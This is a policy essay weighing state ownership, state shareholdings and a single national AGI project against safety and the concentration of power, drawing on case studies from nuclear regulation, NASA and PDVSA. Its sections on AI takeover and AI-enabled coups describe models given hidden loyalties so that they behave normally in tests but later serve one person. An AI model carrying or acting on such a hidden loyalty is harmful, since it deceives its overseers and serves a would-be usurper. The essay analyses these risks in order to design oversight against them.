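State ownership would not by itself make AI development safer. American public utilities and hospitals break environmental rules somewhat more often than private ones, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tended to put the industry's growth ahead of safety. The best safety argument for a single national project is that American labs would stop racing each other, but someone outside the project would need the power to halt it.

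### Who can stop unsafe work?

An AI model can cause serious harm if people misuse it or its developers lose control of it. Preventing this harm depends partly on who can stop dangerous work and who benefits if it continues.

| Arrangement | Who can stop unsafe work | Who gains if it goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Competing private labs | Each lab's managers and board, and the government for some releases | Investors, managers and staff |
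| Labs with a minority state owner | The same people, plus government directors if the stake comes with board seats | Investors, managers, staff and the state |
| State facilities run by private firms | The operator, and the agency that owns the site | The operator, and the agency that wants the results |
| A single state project | Its leaders, the president and, more slowly, Congress | Officials who have promised to finish it |

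A stake on Intel's terms would give the government a financial reason to want a lab to continue its work, but no new way to stop it. The Sanders bill would do more for safety because it would put directors with a public-safety duty on each lab's board.

If a lab trained its models in a federal data centre, officials could turn off the power, but they would probably work for the agency that wanted the model. Contractors run American nuclear weapons plants for the Energy Department under a similar arrangement. An independent safety board inspects the plants, and the department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

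### Do public owners follow the rules?

The most relevant study of ownership, *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015), compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American environmental laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities. The comparison adjusts for differences between states and years, past violations, local incomes and several features of the facilities.

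| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Out of compliance with air rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely, not statistically significant |
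| Formal action after a water violation | About 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

The gap in each of the two air-violation measures is only about one percentage point, and it stops being statistically significant when the comparison includes every kind of facility in the federal air-pollution records. That broader comparison mixes very different businesses, so the narrower one is probably more reliable.

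Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to the different pressures on public and private managers. A public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for new equipment, while a private utility can usually pass the cost on to its customers. A regulator who fines a public agency takes money from the public, and cannot credibly threaten to close a town's only water supplier. Public agencies also have political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost its legal fight over the Tellico Dam, Congress gave it an exemption.

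A state AGI project would be even harder to punish, because the government would have declared it vital to national security. The result on testing and reporting is the most worrying for such a project, because AI safety also depends heavily on people running tests and promptly reporting bad results. Failing to take samples is mostly the fault of management, whereas river pollution can cause a health violation under any owner.

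Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and the study is about public ownership in general rather than small shareholdings. It is therefore more relevant to a state project than to a 5 per cent federal stake. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as alternatives to privatization.

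Federal control of the railways is less useful as a test, because the heavy wartime traffic that led to the takeover could also have made accidents more likely. One of the deadliest train wrecks in American history killed about 100 people near Nashville in July 1918, while the government was running the railways, but even a bad year for accidents would not show that federal control was dangerous.

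### Nuclear plants after a sale

Beginning in the late 1990s, American utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold and those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales.

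The measures included fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. In a 2014 summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman described the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare. The proposed explanation is that the new owners sold power at market prices and lost a lot of money whenever a reactor shut down, so they had good reason to maintain it well. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the reactors became about 10 per cent more efficient, mainly because they had fewer and shorter outages.

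The safety improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods for one main measure, unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. The more cautious conclusion is that the sales did not make the plants noticeably less safe.

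The sellers were also private companies, namely investor-owned utilities with regulated prices (Karney, 2019, *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*). The study therefore compares two kinds of private incentive and provides no direct evidence about state ownership.

The nuclear case suggests that a profit motive can help safety when a lab earns money from a model, because the lab then has a reason to prevent any incident that would take the model off the market. A secret state project with no customers would not have that reason. But Hausman stresses that the nuclear explanation depends on a strong regulator who can shut unsafe plants, and that owners have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe when the law limits their liability. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also skip repairs, and a lab running out of money could be similarly tempted to skip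 safety tests.

### The agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Two years later, a company applied to build an advanced reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own safety advisers reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

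While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August 1956. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a construction permit, on the condition that the company resolve the safety questions before running the reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one commissioner in the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit without being satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay an important programme.

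The AEC also refused to give the safety report to the governor of Michigan. Members of Congress learned of it only because the commissioner who later voted against the permit mentioned it at a budget hearing. The reactor eventually got its operating licence, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. No dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

The AEC did not own this reactor, so its conflict of interest came from its duty to help the industry grow. Officials could easily see whether companies were building reactors, but had to judge whether the reactors were safe. The NRC history says officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the plants. It adds that the AEC did take safety seriously and based its rules on the best science available.

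After the 1956 dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Congress instead made the safety advisers' reports public and required hearings on reactor applications. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies, according to NRC's *Our History*. In October 1974, after the AEC had both promoted and regulated nuclear power for 20 years, President Ford signed the law that split it, and the two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

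### Deadlines at NASA

A state project can be rushed even without a commercial competitor. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch.

The shuttle's original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris. But foam came off on most missions, and the shuttle returned safely each time, so NASA's managers came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that large pieces had come off one part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights with good enough pictures to tell.

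One of these pieces hit another part of the shuttle's launch system in October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch. The investigators concluded that the deadline for finishing a section of the International Space Station encouraged managers to keep flying. Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the inquiry, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while ordinary workers all said there was a lot, according to Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*.

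After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission found that budget cuts had left NASA's safety staff without enough people, independence or authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much stronger system, but described a safety culture struggling to preserve what remained of an earlier one.

The accident shows that removing competitors would not remove deadlines. A national AGI project would probably face more deadline pressure than NASA did, since officials would fear that China might finish first. A series of AI models that misbehaved without causing a disaster could also make each new warning seem less serious, as the foam strikes did. The accident does not show that a company would have done better, because there was no private shuttle to compare with NASA's and contractors did much of the work.

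### The Commerce Department's conflict of interest

The Commerce Department negotiated the government's stake in Intel, administers export controls on chips and AI models, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Its secretary therefore has an interest in the value of chip companies and also decides where they can sell their products. For now this conflict is fairly small, because the controls mostly affect Nvidia's chips rather than Intel's.

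A government stake in a lab would give officials more reason to go easy on it, as Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect. If a failed safety test delayed a model and cut the value of a $1.75 trillion lab by a tenth, a state with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $8.75 billion on paper. The federal government could easily absorb that loss, but a president might not want to explain it to millions of households that held the shares.

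The conflict could also make officials too strict with other companies. If the government had owned part of OpenAI in June 2026, its export order against Anthropic would have helped its own investment. Even if officials had acted only for security reasons, Anthropic and its customers would have had reason to doubt their motives. That would make the next safety order harder to defend.

Supporters of state ownership can argue that an owner can demand safety measures that a regulator cannot. A regulator usually needs a legal rule to enforce, and AI can change faster than officials write rules. A director appointed by the state can ask to see a worrying test result the same week and vote to postpone a training run, even if no law requires the delay. An owner can also accept lower profits for safety, whereas a regulator may have to justify a restriction in court.

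This is a good argument for board seats with a clear safety mandate, but a poor one for non-voting shares. The study of public utilities gives some reason to doubt that public owners would use their power this way. The government could also get similar rights without a financial interest in the lab's success. A contract to use a model, or a lease on a federal data centre, could require safety tests and let officials suspend the work if the results were bad.

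Moving the shares to the Treasury, or the testing centre to an independent agency, would reduce the conflict of interest inside Commerce. The president would still appoint the people in charge of each, and could dismiss the testers unless Congress gave them fixed terms and protection from removal.

### Would one project race less?

When several labs compete, one that pauses for safety may lose customers, staff and investors to the others. The labs have published policies on when they would stop, but Hastings-Woodhouse argues that competition is likely to undermine these policies. In 2025 Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying about other American labs.

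The number of labs affects safety. Suppose four labs have each trained a model they should stop developing, and each lab has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly continuing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If racing doubles each lab's chance to 20 per cent, the figure rises to 59 per cent. A single project with a 10 per cent chance of a mistake would be much safer.

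A single project with worse judgement could be riskier than four separate labs. With deadlines like NASA's and no outside critics, its chance of wrongly carrying on might be 40 per cent. If each of the four labs has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one wrongly carries on is 34 per cent. Regulation could also make the labs safer without a merger, since a regulator who caught half of their mistakes would cut that 34 per cent to about 19 per cent.

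Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that competition sometimes improves safety. Labs examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers by making safer products. Teams inside a single project could also race each other. The note concludes that one project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much.

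A nationalized project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could speed up the work and give the United States a longer lead, some of which it could use for a pause. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and a large state project might be slower and less inventive.

Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead, as jhallard estimated for early 2026. If merging the labs makes them 20 per cent faster and China's pace does not change, the lead grows to nine months after ten months of work, enough for a six-month safety pause. If China also speeds up by 20 per cent, the lead stays at seven months. If bureaucracy instead slows the American project by 10 per cent while China speeds up by 20 per cent, the lead falls to four months, and a six-month pause would put China ahead.

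Politics could make it harder to pause even if the project had a longer lead. If the government justified the project by the need to beat China, its leaders would find it awkward to stop just before reaching AGI. Forethought guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that centralizing AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

### Secrecy

A state project would probably be secret, partly to stop China from stealing the model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy makes losing control of AI more likely. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system smarter than people will do what its developers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. If only a few insiders know what the best model can do, outside scientists cannot help solve it or point out mistakes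 in the insiders' reasoning. His argument also applies to private labs that keep their strongest models secret.

The AEC case gives this some support, since Congress began to reform reactor licensing only after the safety advisers' doubts became known. Secrecy does have a safety benefit, because it makes it harder to steal a model, and a stolen model could end up with people who would remove its safeguards. But this benefit is uncertain for a single project, which Forethought notes might have better security than several labs but would also attract more serious attacks.

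A project could keep its weights and training methods secret while publishing test results and its reasons for thinking a model was safe. Outside scientists could then examine both. Officials might still resist, because China could also use the test results to judge how far the project had progressed.

### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a single government project, and asks how to make one less dangerous. The paper promises four priorities but names three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep open the option of abandoning a fast route to AGI, and plan from the start for what happens afterwards. It then proposes seven safety features:

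1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a dangerous capability. Staff can dissent without fear of retaliation.
2. **Pause protocols.** Crossing a defined risk threshold stops the work. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once, but a longer pause needs approval from senior people.
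3. **Board oversight.** A civilian board of technical experts has legal power to approve or forbid large training runs and the use of new models inside the project.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the safety work is effective. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe and has no part in managing the risk.
5. **A geopolitics division.** Specialists track rival countries and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
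6. **A verification project.** Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board limits what AI systems may do when they help with research, and oversight increases as they speed the work up.

Several of these address the failures at the AEC and NASA. Separate risk estimates would make it harder for managers to talk themselves into accepting a danger, and a junior engineer could stop a training run without first convincing a manager who had a deadline. The paper compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can trigger a stop. It acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse the power, which is one reason longer pauses would need senior approval.

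To pass each checkpoint, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The checkpoints come before and after the main training, before the project uses the model internally, and before it gives the model more access to computers or data. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

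A project set up to win a race would be under great pressure to drop that rule. Its board would therefore need the power to refuse permission even when the project's leaders disagreed. The nuclear weapons safety board lacks this power, so the paper recommends that Congress give it to the AI board.

Most of the seven features do not require the government to own anything. Congress could require private labs to submit safety cases to an independent board, protect people who report dangers and let staff halt a training run. It could also set the same pause threshold for every American lab, which would provide much of the safety benefit of a single project without a merger.

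The features would help most if they were in place before a national project began, but a government that launched one in an emergency might put them off. Congress created the nuclear weapons safety board in a defence law for fiscal year 1989, more than 40 years after the Manhattan Project built the first bombs.

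## What does each path do to the concentration of power?

A single state-run AGI project would probably concentrate power more than any of the proposed shareholdings, because one president would control both the government and the country's best AI. The effect of a shareholding depends mostly on who casts the state's votes and whether the lab can still refuse what officials want.

### Who votes the shares?

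Shareholders elect a lab's directors, the directors choose a chief executive, and the chief executive gives the orders to train a model. A shareholder cannot give those orders, and one with 5 per cent of the votes has very little say in who does. The table therefore covers the case in which the state has a majority.

| Who votes the state's shares | What they could get a lab to do | Who could refuse |
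|---|---|---|
| The president | Replace its managers and train models for the government's purposes | Directors and staff, who could resign |
| A government department | The same | The department's head, whom the president could then dismiss |
| An independent commission | Whatever its legal mandate allows | Commissioners, if the law protects them from dismissal |
| A passive fund | Nothing, if outside managers vote its shares | The outside managers |

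The US government already uses two of these arrangements. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and has to vote them with the board in most cases. U.S. Steel's charter gives the golden share's veto to Trump or someone he chooses while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

Senator Sanders's bill would create an independent commission, whose members the president could dismiss only for serious failings. That protection may be weak. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission and the National Labor Relations Board, who had similar protection, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out of office while their lawsuits continued. If a president could dismiss members of the AI commission in the same way, the commission would be little more independent than an executive department.

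The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* attacks the bill as a danger to freedom. That charge much better fits a commission controlled by the president than the one in the bill, where any decision would need the support of several members from lists that congressional leaders drew up.

Private shareholders are a further check, even as a minority, because they can sue directors who sacrifice the company's interests to the government's. If the state bought every share, nobody would be left to bring such a suit, so moving from 90 to 100 per cent ownership could matter more than it seems.

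### One project or several?

In Forethought's 2024 note on whether the West should have a single AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worry mainly that a merged project would concentrate power. It would have the chips and staff of all the labs, and no rival would have both the skill to spot its misconduct and a reason to expose it. It would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone outside might have only much weaker AI. It would also become closer to the White House, because a president can pay far more attention to one project than to five.

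Congress could limit these effects by requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and by barring it from lobbying or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that a powerful project could abandon such rules, whereas a lab with competitors has to sell good models to survive. They had not seen a plan that looked nearly strong enough.

They are still very unsure that one project would be worse than several, and they list ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could protect its models from theft, or regulation might fail to stop the labs from racing. China might also be unable to speed up in response to a merger.

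The weakest part of Hadshar and Davidson's case is the comparison with AI takeover, in which AI systems end up in control. After a takeover, it would hardly matter how widely people had shared power beforehand. Hadshar and Davidson discuss this risk but did not model how it trades off against the risk of dictatorship. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates.

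Whether merging AGI projects into one is worthwhile depends on how likely a takeover is without the merger. Suppose, for illustration, that the merger would cut the chance of a takeover by a quarter but add 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a takeover is 8 per cent, the merger removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so it does more harm than good. If the chance is 40 per cent, the merger removes 10 points and is clearly worthwhile.

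Hadshar and Davidson would dispute the first assumption. They doubt that centralizing would reduce takeover risk by much, because they expect China to race harder in response. A high estimate of takeover risk therefore justifies a single project only if there is also good reason to think the project would lower that risk.

### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and they fail if too few cooperate. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would make their cooperation much less important.

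The report describes three dangers. Leaders might openly build AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone might hide a loyalty in a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but later serves that person. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

A president is best placed to demand open loyalty, because a president already commands the armed forces and can describe loyalty as discipline. A lab's chief executive may be better placed to hide a loyalty in a model, especially one that the army will use. Government directors on the lab's board could make this harder by insisting on outside audits, but non-voting shares would make no difference.

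Merging the labs would make a hidden loyalty harder to find, since fewer independent experts could examine the model. Competition between labs would not fully protect against this, because a chief executive in a close race has an excuse to skip audits, and one of several labs could still have a bad leader.

The report's main remedies work under any owner. Developers and governments can agree on rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, test models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These remedies would be hardest to enforce in a state-run project, because the government would be checking itself.

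### Does a state stake keep the dual veto?

In Bostrom's investor-owned model, the government can forbid a company to build or sell something, and the company can decline to build what the government wants. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto". In a Manhattan Project for AGI, the government, or perhaps only a small part of it, would decide alone. Bostrom notes that only a few congressional leaders knew about the original project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president on Franklin Roosevelt's death.

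Suppose the company and the government each have a 30 per cent chance of approving an abusive plan. If they decide independently, the chance that both approve is 9 per cent. If the government controls the company's board, the chance rises to 30 per cent.

A passive stake of 5 per cent would leave the company's veto intact but slightly weaken the government's, because blocking a valuable model would cost the state money. Under the Sanders bill, the company's veto would partly pass to the commission. That could be an improvement if the commissioners were independent, since a refusal would no longer depend on one chief executive. But if the president controlled the commission, one person would have strong influence over both vetoes.

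A company can also find it hard to refuse the government even before the state owns any of its shares. Intel's board approved the government's deal in August 2025 after a Commerce Department lawyer warned of consequences if it refused, though Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. A dual veto gives no protection when the president and the chief executive want the same thing, or when a company uses its AI in secret.

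Bostrom expects that if progress is very fast, regulation would be too slow, and the government might need to meet regularly with the company or place its own representatives inside it. This would improve oversight, but officials and managers who make decisions together every day may find it harder to refuse each other, whether or not the state owns shares.

### The case that private owners have too much power

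Some supporters of nationalization think power is already dangerously concentrated. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a handful of "oligarchs" control a weapon of mass destruction, and that people outside the labs cannot tell whether the labs are building something that could cause human extinction or merely inflating a financial bubble.

Ackerman opens with a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model's release if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. He unfairly takes this to mean that Anthropic would permit AI to hurt up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms acceptable or legal. Still, a company that helps write the rule for when the state may stop it does have a lot of power.

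In a preface to the column *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls nationalization a question of sovereignty. He wants the government to nationalize without compensating the owners, and thinks it could use the Defense Production Act to do so. But the Constitution requires compensation, and the act no longer allows requisition.

Ackerman also objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". An earlier Forever Wars column, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, discusses the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. But a takeover under the Defense Production Act would probably bring the labs even closer to the Pentagon. To avoid this, Congress would have to put the labs under a civilian agency and limit what the armed forces could ask of that agency.

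Schneier and Sanders make a milder case for public ownership. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to be more trustworthy than the companies already developing AI, and market pressures then changed both labs. A public owner could instead train models to follow democratic values. Voters can also remove a president, but not the head of OpenAI. This is an advantage of public ownership, but it depends on voters knowing what the project is doing, and they would know very little about a secret one.

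Public ownership also gives power only to the citizens of one country. Bostrom compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had an equal share in a national project and foreigners had none, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world.

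Within the United States, the comparison is reversed. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, whereas each citizen would have an equal stake in Bostrom's idealized national project. So the democratic argument for public ownership is fairly strong for Americans and weak for everyone else.

Private owners' power will also depend on how many labs survive. Forethought expects the high cost of training to reduce their number, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brought in $300 billion a year and each project cost $100 billion a year, three labs could split the market equally and break even. If each project cost $200 billion, only one lab could cover its costs. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one, and the case for putting public directors on the board would be much stronger.

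### What the staff of Venezuela's oil company could stop

The Venezuelan state had owned all of Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA) since its creation in 1976, but ownership did not give the government full control. According to Hellinger (2016), in *Oil and the Chávez Legacy*, PDVSA's executives broke free from state control in the 15 years before Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998.

In February 2002 Chávez dismissed PDVSA's president and appointed a new board. Many managers considered the new directors inexperienced political appointees and called a strike in April. Chávez responded by firing seven top managers on live television. That strike ended with a failed coup against him. In December the company's staff joined a general strike and shut down most of the country's oil production and exports.

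The government banned the strike and then fired more than 18,000 people, nearly half the workforce, according to Human Rights Watch's *Organized Labor*. Mares and Altamirano (2007), in *Venezuela's PDVSA and World Energy Markets*, report that the firings removed 67 per cent of the company's executives, 56 per cent of its professionals and 61 per cent of its auditing staff.

Until then, the staff had limited how far a president could use the company for political ends, because they could resist his appointments and make a confrontation very expensive by stopping the oil. Afterwards Chávez picked the managers himself. *Left turn*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a director saying that the company should be "subordinated to the needs of the state". PDVSA moved money from investment to political and social programmes. It also stopped filing accounts with the US securities regulator,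 and in October 2006 it published a single page of results for the previous year.

Chávez won, but the strike cost the oil industry about $20 billion, by an estimate that Human Rights Watch cites. Afterwards PDVSA had to bring workers out of retirement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*. Mares and Altamirano found that the company had still not recovered its earlier capacity several years later. A leader who cared more about output might have compromised.

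Staff who can block an elected government also have power, and they can use it to protect their own position. The strikers were not neutral defenders of the public interest. Chávez had been elected, and his government called the strike an "oil coup". The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers' rights, accepted that many of the demands were political but judged the strike legitimate because others concerned economic policy and the running of the company. Hellinger credits Chávez with bringing the country enormous financial benefits by restoring state control. Hults, in *Law and Oil in Venezuela*, worries about how much power Chávez gathered but thinks his government gave poor people a more assertive role.

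If a lab relied on automated researchers, its human researchers would lose most of their power to check a president by threatening to leave. A president who controlled the lab's chips and model weights could dismiss them without stopping the work. Chávez, by contrast, had to accept years of lower oil production to get rid of PDVSA's staff.

Fewer people would also know about an abusive plan. If the plan needed 100 researchers, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. If it needed only five, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

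The AI systems might refuse as well. But thousands of copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, and whoever controls the training could try to change them all at once. Outside audits and firm rules on model behavior therefore become more important as the number of human researchers falls.

### Separating the income from the control

A government can give the public a share of AI profits without giving officials control of the labs. The Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement fund for US federal employees, invests in shares of many companies, but the law forbids its board and other government agencies from voting those shares, so outside investment managers vote them. An AI fund could follow the same rule or hold non-voting shares.

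This would restrain the state but leave the labs' existing owners in charge. Bostrom suggests that a company could have several classes of shares, with the most powerful carrying 1,000 votes each. If those made up 1 per cent of the shares and the rest carried one vote each, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would get 1 per cent of the profits and 91 per cent of the votes. Ackerman's complaint about private power would be as strong as before.

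If the state does vote its shares, staggered terms can stop a new president from replacing everyone who votes them at once. Alaska's oil fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, has six trustees. Two are heads of state departments and four are members of the public with staggered four-year terms. A new governor can choose both department heads immediately and usually one public trustee a year, so they can pick four of the six within about two years.

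Longer terms would protect an AI commission better. With seven members and one seven-year term ending each year, a president normally wouldn't have appointed a majority until the fourth year. But staggered terms don't help if the president can dismiss the members.

A sale deadline limits how long the state has influence. During the pandemic in 2020, Germany's Economic Stabilisation Fund bought 20 per cent of the airline Lufthansa. It agreed not to vote on routine shareholder business and to sell its shares by October 2023, and it sold the last of them in September 2022. The same rule would suit a rescue of a failing lab, but not a fund meant to pay households for decades. AGI might also arrive before the deadline.

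Courts can enforce limits like these if someone has the right to sue. Members of the Thrift Savings Plan can ask a federal court to stop the people who run it from breaking their legal duties. An AI fund could give a similar right to households, the lab's other shareholders and its staff.

Court review only helps if it is fast. Three years after the PDVSA firings, Venezuelan courts had not heard 80 per cent of the workers' appeals. Officials who controlled a lab could copy its weights in much less time than that. The law could suspend any disputed use of the state's votes until a judge had ruled, so that delay would not help the government.

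A state-run project would need different limits, because it could have no shares. Forethought suggests restricting such a project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. If one lab pulled far ahead without a merger, the law could require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The leader would still be very powerful, but its rivals would have models good enough to examine its work and compete for its customers.
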